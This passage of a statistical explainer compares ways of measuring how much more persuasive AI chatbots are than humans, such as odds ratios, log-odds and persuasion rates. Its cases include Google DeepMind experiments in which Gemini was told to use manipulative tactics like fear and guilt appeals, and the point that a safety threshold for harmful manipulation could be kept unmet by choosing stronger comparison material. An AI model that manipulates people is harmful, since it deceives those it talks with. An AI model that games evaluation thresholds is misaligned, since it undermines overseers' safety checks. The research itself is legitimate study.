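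The same goes for the "index method", which calculates many separate ratios and averages them. A persuasion researcher might calculate one ratio per issue. If an AI has an effect of 14 points on each of four issues and humans have effects of 8, 8, 8 and 0.5, the ratios are 1.75, 1.75, 1.75 and 28. Their average is 8.3, almost entirely because of the last issue. Dividing the AI's average effect by the humans' average effect gives 2.3.

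### From "nearly 3x" to "more than 3x"

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues described the AI as "nearly 3x more effective" than the canvassers, and in the November version they raised this to more than three times. Their June estimates were 17.2 pence for the AI and 6.4 for the canvassers, a ratio of 2.7. In November, their estimate for the canvassers was almost the same, but their estimate for the AI was 4 pence higher. Both versions report the same figures for how many more people gave and how much more donors gave, so the researchers probably changed their estimation method rather than the data.

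The ratio's uncertainty changed more than the headline figure did. In June the canvassers' interval ran from 0.0 to 12.8, so the ratio was close to having no upper limit. It had one because the canvassers' effect was just significant (p = 0.048), but that limit was in the hundreds. The lower limit was 1.6. The change from "nearly" to "more than" three is very weak evidence about AI, because both figures lie well inside both ranges.

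### More donors, larger gifts and the missing averages

The AI's advantage over the canvassers came partly from a 6.0-point lead in the share of people who gave anything and partly from donors giving an average of 12.9 pence more. These figures don't add up to 14.7 because the second applies only to donors.

The paper's main text gives no average donation for each group, but the two parts restrict what the averages could be. If *s* is the share of the canvassers' persuadees who gave and *g* their average gift in pence, then

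(*s* + 0.060) × (*g* + 12.9) − *s* × *g* ≈ 14.7

No share can exceed 100% and no gift can exceed £1, so *s* must be between about 67% and 94%. For example, if 80% of the people the canvassers tried to persuade donated, giving an average of 60 pence each, the canvassers would have raised 48 pence per person and the AI about 63. Across all possible combinations, the level ratio is between roughly 1.25 and 1.5, compared with an effect ratio of 3.2. These bounds are rough because the published figures are adjusted estimates and may not fit together exactly.

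On the same assumptions, larger gifts account for roughly 60 to 85% of the lead. That split is harder to interpret than the total because the AI persuaded some people to give who would otherwise have given nothing. If those people gave small amounts, they lowered the average gift among the AI's donors, and 12.9 pence would understate the AI's influence on everyone else.

For a charity, the low level ratio matters as much as the high effect ratio. Everyone in the experiment could donate, and on these figures even the control group must have given at least 20 pence per person. On a doorstep, the canvasser also makes the request, and households that nobody visits usually give nothing. If the request alone brings in much of the money, replacing canvassers with an equally welcome AI would raise takings by closer to 25 to 50% than to threefold.

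The size of the gifts is a separate problem. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the paper "overstates its own results substantially", because donations of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real giving. AppcoUK's own record supports this concern. Its campaign for Save the Children raised an average of £36.50 per donor, while the persuadees were deciding about money they had only just received. Hackenburg and colleagues also call the decision low-stakes. The estimate correctly describes what people did with the £1, but no confidence interval covers the uncertainty in generalising from that to a monthly direct debit.

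### Five to ten months later

The researchers also asked persuadees from the attitude experiments for their views again 5 to 10 months after the conversations, and most of the persuasion had worn off.

| | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI effect | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human effect | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Effect ratio | 1.8 | nearly 5 |

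AI's lead over humans shrank by almost three-quarters, while the ratio of their effects more than doubled. A journalist could use the same four effects to report that AI's advantage had mostly disappeared or that AI was now five times as persuasive as humans.

Only the first headline would be sound. The interval for the human effect includes zero, so the ratio has no upper limit and could even be negative. If the true human effect were 0.01 points, the AI's 1.9 would be 190 times as large, and if it were −0.1, the ratio would be −19. Fieller's method returns a range in two pieces, with all values above a lower limit and all values below a separate, negative limit. This range is correct, though it looks absurd, because the data are consistent with both a tiny positive denominator and a tiny negative one. Rounding alone matters when the effects are this small, since the unrounded value of 1.9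 / 0.4 could be anything from about 4.1 to 5.6.

These results are also too uncertain to show that persuasion by AI lasts longer. The AI kept about 15% of its original effect and the humans about 5%, but the human percentage is as uncertain as the 0.4 points it is calculated from. If both effects had faded in the same proportion, the humans would have kept 1.1 points, 0.7 more than was measured. That difference is smaller than the margin of error for any single group of human persuaders in the original experiments, so the ratio may have stayed at 1.8.

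## Odds ratios and log-odds

An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome after talking with an AI by the odds after talking with a human, where the odds are the number of people who show the outcome for each person who doesn't. It doesn't divide by the human effect, so it avoids the huge values that make some effect ratios useless when that effect is small. It also has no maximum, whereas an effect ratio can't reach 10 if the human effect is more than a tenth of the largest possible effect. With an odds ratio of 10, if 50% of people agree after talking with a human, 91% agree after talking with an AI. If 95% agree after talking with a human, 99.5% agree after talking with an AI.

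Odds ratios also treat supporters and opponents alike. Suppose 80% support a policy after talking with an AI and 60% after talking with a human. The AI's group has a third more supporters (80/60) but half as many opponents (20/40), so the size of the level ratio depends on whether we count supporters or opponents. The odds ratio is (80/20) / (60/40) = 2.67 for support and 1 / 2.67 for opposition. Their logarithms are +0.98 and −0.98, which are equally far from zero.

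### Log-odds as strength of evidence

Log-odds have a meaning in the theory of belief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, becomes an addition on this scale:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and then learns a fact with a likelihood ratio of 4. Their odds go from 0.25 to 1, so their belief rises to 50%. For someone who starts at 80%, the same fact moves the odds from 4 to 16 and the belief to 94%. The first person moves 30 points and the second only 14, but both add log(4) = 1.39 to their log-odds.

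This gives a reason to expect smaller effects near the ends of the scale even if everyone responds sensibly to the same argument. But the reading has limits. Evidence adds up only if it is new, so a second conversation that repeats the facts of the first should add nothing. A rating of 70 for a higher pension age expresses a degree of support, not a 70% belief that something is true. The reading suits factual questions best, such as those in the quiz by Schoenegger and colleagues, but even there it describes one person's belief, not the share of people who give an answer.

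### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Logistic regression is the usual way to estimate an odds ratio from yes-or-no outcomes. Its simplest form is

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × AI

where AI is 1 for someone who talked with an AI and 0 for someone in the comparison group. Software finds the *a* and *b* that make the observed answers most likely. Then *a* is the log-odds in the comparison group and e^*b* is the odds ratio.

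Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported their main results as odds ratios. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The comparison group read one-sided information cards, while the other participants had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro. Under "explicit steering", the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. Under "non-explicit steering", it had only a goal and an instruction not to deceive.

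Participants gave a position from 0 to 100 before and after the persuasion attempt. In the policy experiments, this was their support for a policy. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments, they chose between two fictitious supplements. People who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Everyone else counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

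On policy, 174 of 553 people flipped after reading the cards, and 263 of about 536 flipped after talking with the explicitly steered AI. The regression gives *a* = log(174/379) = −0.78 and *b* = 0.74, so the odds ratio is e^0.74 = 2.10. The same calculation for the other outcomes, using the counts in the paper's appendix, gives the shares behind each odds ratio:

| Outcome | Domain | Cards | AI, explicit steering | Difference | Level ratio | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
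|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | Policy | 31.5% | 49.1% | 17.6 pp | 1.6 | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Flipped | Finance | 35.2% | 65.1% | 30.0 pp | 1.9 | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Flipped | Health | 46.3% | 55.1% | 8.7 pp | 1.2 | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Strengthened | Policy | 46.8% | 56.2% | 9.4 pp | 1.2 | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Strengthened | Finance | 16.8% | 49.1% | 32.2 pp | 2.9 | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
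| Strengthened | Health | 57.7% | 58.7% | 1.0 pp | 1.0 | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |

The largest odds ratio is 4.76, but people were 2.9 times as likely to strengthen their preference after talking with the AI as after reading the cards. The two finance results also differ more in odds ratio than in percentage points. The AI added 32 points to one outcome and 30 to the other, but the odds ratios are 4.76 and 3.44, mainly because the first outcome was rarer among people who read the cards.

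King (2026) wrote in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the research, that the AI was least effective on health. The odds ratios support this, but they measure the AI's effect beyond that of the cards. After talking with the explicitly steered AI, 59% of eligible people strengthened their preference in the health experiments, compared with 49% in finance. The health cards were much more persuasive than the finance cards. Akbulut and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that the health cards were written as reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

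The AI may also have been weaker on health, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic. Under non-explicit steering, 50.0% of participants strengthened their preference with the AI, compared with 57.7% with the cards, an odds ratio of 0.73. A control group that read nothing one-sided would be needed to tell whether the AI was weak or the cards were strong.

In the policy conversations, instructing the AI to manipulate raised the share of its replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. The share of people who flipped rose only from 45.7% to 49.1%, which could easily be chance. There were also large differences between countries, mostly between India and the other two. The country tests compared how often people changed their views or acted, not how much more often they did so with the AI than with the cards, so they don't establish that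 AI is more persuasive in one country than another.

Similar odds ratios can correspond to quite different numbers of people. On policy, explicit steering raised the share willing to sign a petition from 33.6% to 40.3%, an odds ratio of 1.34. It raised the share who chose to donate from 12.1% to 14.7%, an odds ratio of 1.25 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.58. Among 1,000 people, that is 67 more willing to sign and 26 more who chose to donate.

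The interval around an odds ratio depends on the four counts behind it. For the policy flips,

standard error of the log odds ratio = √(1/263 + 1/273 + 1/174 + 1/379) = 0.126

Moving 1.96 standard errors in either direction multiplies or divides the odds ratio by 1.28, which gives an interval from 1.64 to 2.69. The smallest count contributes most to the standard error, so the estimate becomes very imprecise when almost nobody or almost everybody in one group shows the outcome.

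### Odds ratios as a warning threshold

Google DeepMind used an earlier test of this kind to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro was safe to release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines the relevant danger level as a model able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a plausible result. A lower alert threshold is meant to give early warning. Of the 610 participants in the UK, 421 talked with a model instructed to persuade them and 189 read cards. The company calculated odds ratios for changes in belief, donations and petition signatures.

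Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures but did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the results "did not near alert thresholds" but did not publish the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how much more persuasive a model would need to be to trigger an alert. The company's later *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation among the risks it covers.

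A threshold for the odds ratio, unlike one for the effect ratio, can be reached from any starting level strictly between 0 and 100%. But its strictness depends on how persuasive the cards are, so a company could keep its model below the threshold by writing more persuasive cards. Compared with the cards, the 49.1% of people who flipped on policy with the AI give an odds ratio of 2.1. If the comparison group had read something unrelated and 20% had flipped, the odds ratio would be 3.9.

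The control group in the Gemini test was also small. If half of its 189 members began on the opposite side and a third of those flipped, the interval for a flip odds ratio would run from about 40% below the estimate to 65% above it, even if all 421 other participants talked to a single model. For an estimate of 2, the interval would be 1.2 to 3.3. A cautious threshold should therefore apply to the upper end of the interval, because a small experiment could otherwise miss a dangerous model.

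### Ordered answers and the GPT-4 debates

The best-known odds ratio in this field comes from an experiment in which people debated either OpenAI's GPT-4 or another person. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) described the first 820 participants, and the published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an opponent, one of 30 topics, such as whether the US should keep the penny, and a side to argue. Each debate lasted about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In some debates, the researchers told one opponent the other's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

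Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after, and the researchers recoded the ratings so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. They analysed the answers with a form of ordered logistic regression, also called a proportional-odds model. The model splits the five-point scale into four yes-or-no questions: whether the answer is above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4. Each question has its own starting odds, but the model assumes that switching from a human to an AI opponent multiplies all four odds by the same number.

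GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement than human opponents, an odds ratio of 1.812, with an interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. Here is what that would do if the human group's answers happened to be spread evenly over the five points:

| Answer | After a human | After GPT-4 with personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 80% | 87.9% |
| Above 2 | 60% | 73.1% |
| Above 3 | 40% | 54.7% |
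| Above 4 | 20% | 31.2% |

The average answer would rise from 3.0 to about 3.5. The lead in the raw data was smaller, at 0.36 points, or 9% of the scale's range. Among the first 820 participants, people who debated GPT-4 with personal data moved 0.14 points towards their opponent on average, and people who debated a human without personal data moved 0.22 points away.

Participants moved away from the human persuaders' positions. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves by writing arguments for their own side before reading their opponent's. The experiment had no control group that skipped the debate, so nobody knows how much either opponent persuaded people. An odds ratio comparing AI with humans can be calculated without such a group, but it doesn't show whether the AI persuaded people or only pushed them away less than the humans did. It also can't support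 a claim that the AI was some number of times as persuasive.

GPT-4's lead did not come from writing more, unlike in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The model had instructions to write only one or two sentences per stage, and its human opponents wrote longer texts.

It is unclear whether personal data explains GPT-4's lead over humans. GPT-4 clearly beat humans when it had the data. Without it, GPT-4's odds were only 21.3% higher than those of humans in the 2024 version of the paper, with an interval from −16.7% to 76.6%. The 2025 paper also reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the data, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that finding in an *Author Correction* in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The correct estimate is 48.7% higher odds with the data than without it, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (*P*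 = 0.07), so the difference may be due to chance. Human debaters gained nothing measurable from the same data.

Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, a news summary, describes GPT-4 without personal data as "indistinguishable" from humans. This is right only in that the experiment couldn't distinguish them. The interval includes 77% higher odds for GPT-4, nearly as large an increase as the headline result.

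### "64.4% of the time" and "81% more likely"

The published abstract also says that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive "64.4% of the time" in debate pairs where AI and humans were not equally persuasive. This sounds like a count of wins, but each participant debated only once, so nobody faced both GPT-4 and a human on the same topic. The figure is almost certainly the odds ratio in another form:

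1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

The formula comes from drawing one person at random from each group and asking whether they agree. Let *p* be the probability of agreement in the AI's group and *q* the probability in the human persuader's group. The probability that only the person from the AI's group agrees is *p* × (1 − *q*), and the probability that only the other person agrees is *q* × (1 − *p*). The odds ratio is the first probability divided by the second. So when the two people give different answers, the probability that the person from the AI's group is the one who agrees is odds ratio / (1 + odds ratio).

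That is exact for yes-or-no answers but not for five-point answers. In the evenly spread example above, the AI's persuadee ends up with the higher answer in 49% of pairs, the human's persuadee in 31%, and the other 20% are ties. Among the pairs that aren't tied, the AI wins 61.7%, not 64.4%. That error is small, but omitting the condition that ties are excluded causes a larger one. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* repeats the 64.4% without this condition, and so does the headline of Ticong (2025), *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans*, with the figure rounded.

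Ticong also wrote that the AI was "81% more likely" to shift opinions, and Scimex that it was "64% more persuasive". Neither follows from the results. An odds ratio of 1.812 means different things at different starting levels:

| Share after a human | Share after the AI | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.8% | 6.8 pp | 68% |
| 50% | 64.4% | 14.4 pp | 29% |
| 90% | 94.2% | 4.2 pp | 5% |

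An 81% increase in odds is close to "81% more likely" only when the outcome is very rare. If more than about 55% of the human group agree, an 81% increase in likelihood is impossible because more than 100% of the AI group would have to agree. "64% more persuasive" misreports a share of wins as a relative gain. By the same logic, a persuader that won half the time would be "50% more persuasive" than its opponent, even though it was no better.

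To convert an odds ratio into a share, a reader needs the human group's share *q*:

AI's share = (odds ratio × *q*) / (1 − *q* + odds ratio × *q*)

### Why adjusting changes an odds ratio

Odds ratios have a stranger property than being easy to misread. They can change when researchers adjust for something that is perfectly balanced between the groups. Suppose half of all persuadees are sceptics and half are sympathisers, in equal numbers for the AI and the humans:

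| Persuadees | Agree after a human | Agree after the AI | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 20% | 50% | 30 pp | 4 |
| Sympathisers | 80% | 94.1% | 14.1 pp | 4 |
| Everyone | 50% | 72.1% | 22.1 pp | 2.6 |

The AI multiplies the odds by 4 for sceptics and by 4 for sympathisers, but by only 2.6 for everyone together. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. It happens because odds don't rise in a straight line with shares, not because of bias, since both persuaders had the same mix of people. The overall difference of 22.1 points is the average of the two groups' differences, 30 and 14.1, but the overall odds ratio isn't an average of the two groups' odds ratios.

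Both values are correct. The odds ratio is 4 among people with the same starting attitude and 2.6 in the whole population. Comparing one kind of ratio with the other can mislead. Salvi and colleagues adjusted for participants' first answers, whereas Akbulut and colleagues used raw counts. Even if both experiments had used the same AI, human persuaders, topics and outcomes, the adjusted ratio would tend to be further from 1. Non-collapsibility may also partly explain why Claude's odds ratio for truthful persuasion in the quiz was 1.36 in the raw percentages and 1.54 in the model of individual answers, although that model also left out the easiest questions.

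Adjusting for people's first answer in a linear model makes the estimate more precise. In a logistic model, it also changes what the coefficient measures, so two teams can get different odds ratios from the same data by adjusting for different variables. This is a serious drawback in this field, because almost every experiment asks for people's views beforehand.

Researchers can avoid the problem and still use a logistic model. They fit the model with any adjustments they want, then use it to make two predictions of each participant's chance of agreeing, one as if the participant had talked with the AI and one as if they had talked with a human. The average of each set of predictions is the share of the whole population predicted to agree. In the table above, the averages would be 72.1% and 50% however the researchers had divided people up, provided the model fits.

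### Zero, one hundred and the space just before them

Log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, because calculating them requires taking the logarithm of zero or dividing by zero. If all 50 people in an AI's group agree and 40 of 50 in a human's group agree, the odds ratio is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts, which gives an odds ratio of 26. Adding 0.1 instead gives 126, so the result depends almost entirely on an arbitrary choice. The difference between the groups is 20 percentage points, which can be calculated without adjusting the counts.

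The same problem rules out converting each person's slider rating to log-odds, since many people answer exactly 0 or 100. Someone who drags a slider to the end probably means "very sure" and may well choose 85 after a good counterargument, whereas a Bayesian with a belief of exactly 100% could never change their mind, whatever the evidence. A model that treats the end points as separate answers, such as ordered beta regression, suits these data better.

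Near 0% and 100%, log-odds magnify tiny changes. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does going from 33% to 50%. Among 1,000 people, the first change is one person and the second is about 167. A few careless answers can therefore change the result a lot. Suppose 995 of 1,000 people agree with a statement after talking with an AI and 990 of 1,000 agree after talking with a human, an odds ratio of about 2. If five more people in the AI group click the wrong button, the ratio drops to 1.

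Small shares sometimes matter, which is an argument for the log-odds scale, but the level ratio and the head count also show changes in small shares, and readers don't need to understand odds to use them. Suppose a chatbot raised the share of users willing to join a violent group from 0.1% to 0.2%. Reporting this only as "0.1 percentage points" would hide a doubling. The level ratio is 2, and across ten million users the increase is 10,000 people.

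### Is the effect constant in log-odds?

The best argument for log-odds is that a single number could describe a persuader's effect at every starting level. This is true only if the AI's advantage is constant on that scale. Researchers can test this by having the same persuaders argue the same issue to groups that start at different levels, then checking whether the odds ratio stays the same.

Such tests need large samples. With 500 people in each of four groups (an AI and a human, each at two starting levels) and agreement near 50%, two odds ratios must differ by a factor of about 1.4 for the difference to be statistically significant. An experiment could therefore find odds ratios of 1.5 among sceptics and 2.0 among sympathisers and still be consistent with a constant effect.

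Salvi and colleagues tested a related assumption, that an odds ratio is the same at all four cutoffs on the five-point scale. It didn't hold for the participants' first answers, so they gave those answers a separate coefficient at each cutoff. They found no violation in the effects of the different opponents, but they would probably have missed a moderate one because only 150 people debated GPT-4 with personal data. The quiz results are more encouraging, since Claude's advantage in odds was nearly the same for true and false answers. The Google DeepMind odds ratios range from 0.73 to 4.76, but they can't be used to test the assumption because the tasks and the cards changed along with the starting levels.

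### The case for plain linear regression

Many economists and some psychologists skip odds altogether. In *Logistic or Linear?*, Gomila (2021) argues that linear regression is generally the best way to estimate the effect of an experimental treatment on a yes-or-no outcome. The researcher codes yes as 1 and no as 0 and fits

outcome = *a* + *b* × AI

Here *a* is the comparison group's share and *b* is the difference between the shares. For the policy flips in the Google DeepMind study, *a* is 0.315 and *b* is 0.176, which can be read directly as 17.6 percentage points.

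A straight-line model that includes only the randomised groups can't predict shares below 0 or above 100%, because its predictions are the groups' actual shares. Such impossible predictions, the usual complaint about straight-line models, can appear when researchers add other variables, such as a first rating, but they rarely distort the estimated average effect of a randomised treatment much. Yes-or-no answers vary most when the share is near 50%, so the errors differ in size between groups. Researchers can allow for this with robust standard errors, which most statistical software provides.

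Linear regression is a poor way to predict agreement at a different starting level. If 90% of people would agree after reading the cards, adding 17.6 points gives 107.6%, while the odds ratio of 2.10 gives a believable 95%. That prediction still depends on the assumption that the effect is constant in log-odds.

For decisions about elections and budgets, the difference in percentage points is usually the figure to use, because it converts directly into people or pounds. An odds ratio of 2.10 could mean 176 more supporters per 1,000 people or only 50, depending on the starting level, and a campaign needs to know which. Log-odds are more useful for predicting results at a new starting level, or for checking whether a small lead near the ceiling reflects a weaker persuader. Readers can calculate both the difference and the unadjusted odds ratio from the share in each group, but they can't recover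 either share from an odds ratio alone.

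## Scales that count only the people left to persuade

The persuasion rate expresses an effect as a share of the people who were not already persuaded. A rise of 10 percentage points in support for a policy means persuading half of the non-supporters if 80% of people already support it, but only one in eight if 20% do. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced the rate in 2007 to measure how Fox News affected American votes, and economists now use it widely to compare different kinds of persuasion.

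### The formula

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence, used the rate to compare advertising, canvassing and news media. In words, their formula is

persuasion rate = (difference in outcome / difference in exposure) / share not already persuaded

The difference in outcome is the ordinary effect, such as turnout among people the campaign targeted minus turnout in the control group. The difference in exposure is the share of the targeted group who received the message minus the share of the control group who did. The last term is the share who would not have acted without the message. Researchers usually estimate it from the control group, which works well if few people there received the message.

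With full exposure, the middle term is 1. In a 1920s experiment, a card reminding people to register to vote raised registration from 33% to 42%. The effect is 9 points and 67% were left to persuade, so the rate is 9/67, or 13%.

Canvassers in New Haven in 1998 raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%, but they reached only about 28% of the households on their list. Dividing 2.4 points by 0.28 gives an effect of about 8.6 points among the people they reached. Since 55.2% of the control group didn't vote, the persuasion rate is 8.6/55.2, or about 16%. That is slightly higher than the registration card's rate, even though the canvassing effect looks much weaker.

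The persuasion rate depends on what counts as exposure. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, universal basic income came up at least once for 60% of the covert group, but the chatbot's hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing by 51 instead of 60 makes the persuasion rate 18% higher for the same change in beliefs.

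*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) uses "persuasion rate" differently, to mean the share of people in one condition who chose a sponsored book. It reports a rate of 61.1%, whereas picking at random from the five books would give 20%. If 20% would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, the rate in DellaVigna and Kaplan's sense is 41.1/80, or 51%.

### When the correction changes the comparison

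Suppose support is 60% in the control group, 70% after talking with a human and 80% after talking with an AI. The persuasion rates are 10/40 = 25% for the human and 20/40 = 50% for the AI. Their ratio is 2, the same as the ratio of the effects in percentage points, because both effects are divided by the same 40. Within one experiment with full exposure, using persuasion rates therefore doesn't change the ratio.

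The choice between percentage points and persuasion rate matters when starting levels differ. Suppose one team finds that human persuaders raise support for an unpopular policy from 20% to 40%, and another finds that an AI raises support for a popular one from 80% to 90%. In percentage points, the AI is half as effective as the humans (10 against 20). By persuasion rate, which is the gain divided by the share of people who didn't already support the policy, the AI is twice as effective (50% against 25%). Neither comparison shows which persuader is better, because the policies and the people also differ.

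The starting level also affects how impressive a lead looks. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI led the canvassers by 6.0 points in the share of people who gave anything. Between 67% and 94% of the people the canvassers tried to persuade gave something, which leaves 6% to 33% who gave nothing. AI's lead is therefore equivalent to persuading between about a fifth and all of the people who would have given a canvasser nothing.

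### When only some people receive the message

The usual formula is flawed when exposure is partial. Dividing by the difference in exposure gives the effect among people who received the message because the campaign sent it. The formula then divides this effect by the share of the whole population who were not already persuaded, although the people who received the message may be quite different from that population. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2022) showed that the result is generally not the true persuasion rate for either group and is often too high.

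Take 100 people, 60 of whom already support a policy. A campaign emails all of them, but only 50 open the message. Of those 50, 30 were not already supporters, and the message converts 15 of them. The true rate among readers is 15/30 = 50%. But the formula gives

(0.15 / 0.5) / 0.4 = 75%

because it assumes that only 40% of the readers were left to persuade, when 60% were. If the message had converted 25 of the 30, the formula would have given 125%.

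In a 2019 experiment, Chen and Yang gave students in China free access to the uncensored internet and encouraged them to use it. Jun and Lee recalculated the study's persuasion rates for 11 outcomes and found that six were above 100%, with the highest at 193%.

Researchers usually can't determine the true rate for the whole population, because they don't know how people who never received the message would have responded. In the email example, 10 non-supporters didn't open it. If the email would have converted none of them, the rate for everyone is 15/40 = 37.5%, and if it would have converted all of them, the rate is 25/40 = 62.5%. The lower figure is the ordinary effect divided by the share left to persuade, with no correction for exposure. Jun and Lee recommend always reporting this lower bound. For the New Haven canvassers, the lower bound is 4.3% and the upper bound is 100%, so the published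 16% looks far more certain than the data justify.

Most experiments that compare AI with humans avoid this problem because nearly everyone assigned to a conversation has one. The problem would matter a great deal for a chatbot that only occasionally brings up politics, or for canvassers who find nobody at home.

### People who move the wrong way

Even with full exposure, the persuasion rate is exact only if the persuader loses no existing supporters. An AI that raises support from 60% to 80% might have converted 20 people in every 100 and lost none, or converted 30 and lost 10. The true persuasion rate is 50% in the first case and 75% in the second. It would be 100% if the AI converted all 40 non-supporters and lost 20 supporters.

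The same reasoning puts the human's true rate anywhere from 25% to 100%. So if backlash is possible, the ratio of the two true rates could be anything from 0.5 to 4, although the ratio of net effects is still 2. An experiment that asks for opinions beforehand can at least look for signs of backlash. If supporters abandon the policy more often after talking with the AI than in the control group, some of them are reacting against the AI. A campaign that only counts votes can ignore this uncertainty, because it cares about the net change.

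Jun and Lee (2026) distinguish two rates in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*. The forward rate, the one described so far, is the share of people the persuader won over among those who would not otherwise have supported the policy. The backward rate is the share of people supporting the policy afterwards who would not otherwise have done so.

| | Human | AI | Ratio |
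|---|---|---|---|
| Support (control group 60%) | 70% | 80% | 1.14 |
| Effect | 10 pp | 20 pp | 2 |
| Forward rate | 10/40 = 25% | 20/40 = 50% | 2 |
| Backward rate | 10/70 = 14% | 20/80 = 25% | 1.75 |

The ratio of the backward rates is below 2 because the AI's backward rate is divided by its larger number of supporters. A charity deciding how much credit its canvassers deserve for the donations they collect needs the backward rate. The forward rate is more useful for judging whether a message works on people who are open to it. Jun and Lee point out that an average effect can be small because few people were left to persuade or because the message failed with most of those who were. Better targeting may help in the first case, and a different message may help in the second.

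### Counting the living or the dead

One minus the forward rate is the share of non-supporters whom the persuader fails to win over. In the example, the human leaves 30 of the 40 non-supporters unpersuaded, a ratio of 0.75, and the AI leaves 20, a ratio of 0.5. Medical statisticians call this ratio the "survival ratio" and have argued for decades about whether it is a better way to apply a result from one group of patients to another.

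The argument goes back to the Canadian physician Mindel Sheps, who asked in 1958 whether doctors should "count the living or the dead". *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) explains her answer using two of her examples. A polio vaccine can only help people who would otherwise have caught polio, so its benefit should be measured as a share of them. Smoking can only kill people who would otherwise have lived, so its harm should be measured as a share of that group. Entomologists had worked out the rule for harm by 1925, because they needed to measure how well insect sprays worked when some of the insects would have died anyway.

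*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of scale can change a prediction. A study in Israel found that a Covid vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient whose risk is already 1%, that ratio predicts a risk of 3.2% after vaccination. But the original risk in the study was so low that the vaccine caused myocarditis in only about 27 of every million people who would otherwise have been fine. Applying that share to the patient's 99% chance of being fine predicts a risk of 1.003%.

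A persuasion result can produce similarly different predictions. Here is what four measures predict for other starting levels if an AI raised support from 60% to 80%:

| Measure | Value | From 20% | From 90% | Stays constant if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in points | 20 pp | 40% | 110% | the AI wins the same number per 100 people, however many are left |
| Share divided by control group's share | 1.33 | 27% | 120% | new supporters are a fixed proportion of existing ones |
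| Persuasion rate | 50% | 60% | 95% | the same share of non-supporters is open to conversion, and nobody is put off |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 40% | 96% | everyone's log-odds rise equally, and people within each group start alike |

The persuasion rate and the odds ratio nearly agree for the popular policy, but they are 20 points apart for the unpopular one.

### What would keep the persuasion rate constant

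*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a constant survival ratio with Russian roulette. Each player has a one in six chance of dying from the game, but some would die of other causes during the study anyway. If nobody would die of other causes, the game raises the death rate by 16.7 percentage points. If 60% would, it raises the rate by only 6.7 points, because it can only affect the other 40%. In both groups, five-sixths of the people who would have survived without the game still do.

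Persuasion works like this if an AI has the same chance of converting each remaining non-supporter, however popular the policy is. Huitfeldt and colleagues reach the same result in a slightly different way, using the example of penicillin allergy. If the drug causes a reaction only in people with a certain gene, and the gene is equally common in two groups, then the same share of otherwise unaffected people will react in each group. This assumes the gene is unrelated to people's other risks of a reaction.

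That last condition is doubtful for persuasion. When 90% of people support a policy, most of the remaining 10% have probably heard the main arguments and rejected them. An AI that converts half the non-supporters of an obscure policy might convert very few of these holdouts. But if they haven't been paying attention, they might be easy to win over.

A fixed share of convertible people can keep the survival ratio constant, but Huitfeldt and colleagues proved that this kind of reason can't keep the odds ratio constant. Suppose two groups start at different levels but contain the same share of convertible people. Merging them produces a third group with that share too, so if the share alone determined the odds ratio, all three would have the same one. But a merged group generally has a different odds ratio from its parts. In the earlier example of sceptics and sympathisers, the odds ratio was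 4 in each group and 2.6 overall. The proof doesn't rule out an odds ratio that is constant because opinions follow an S-shaped curve.

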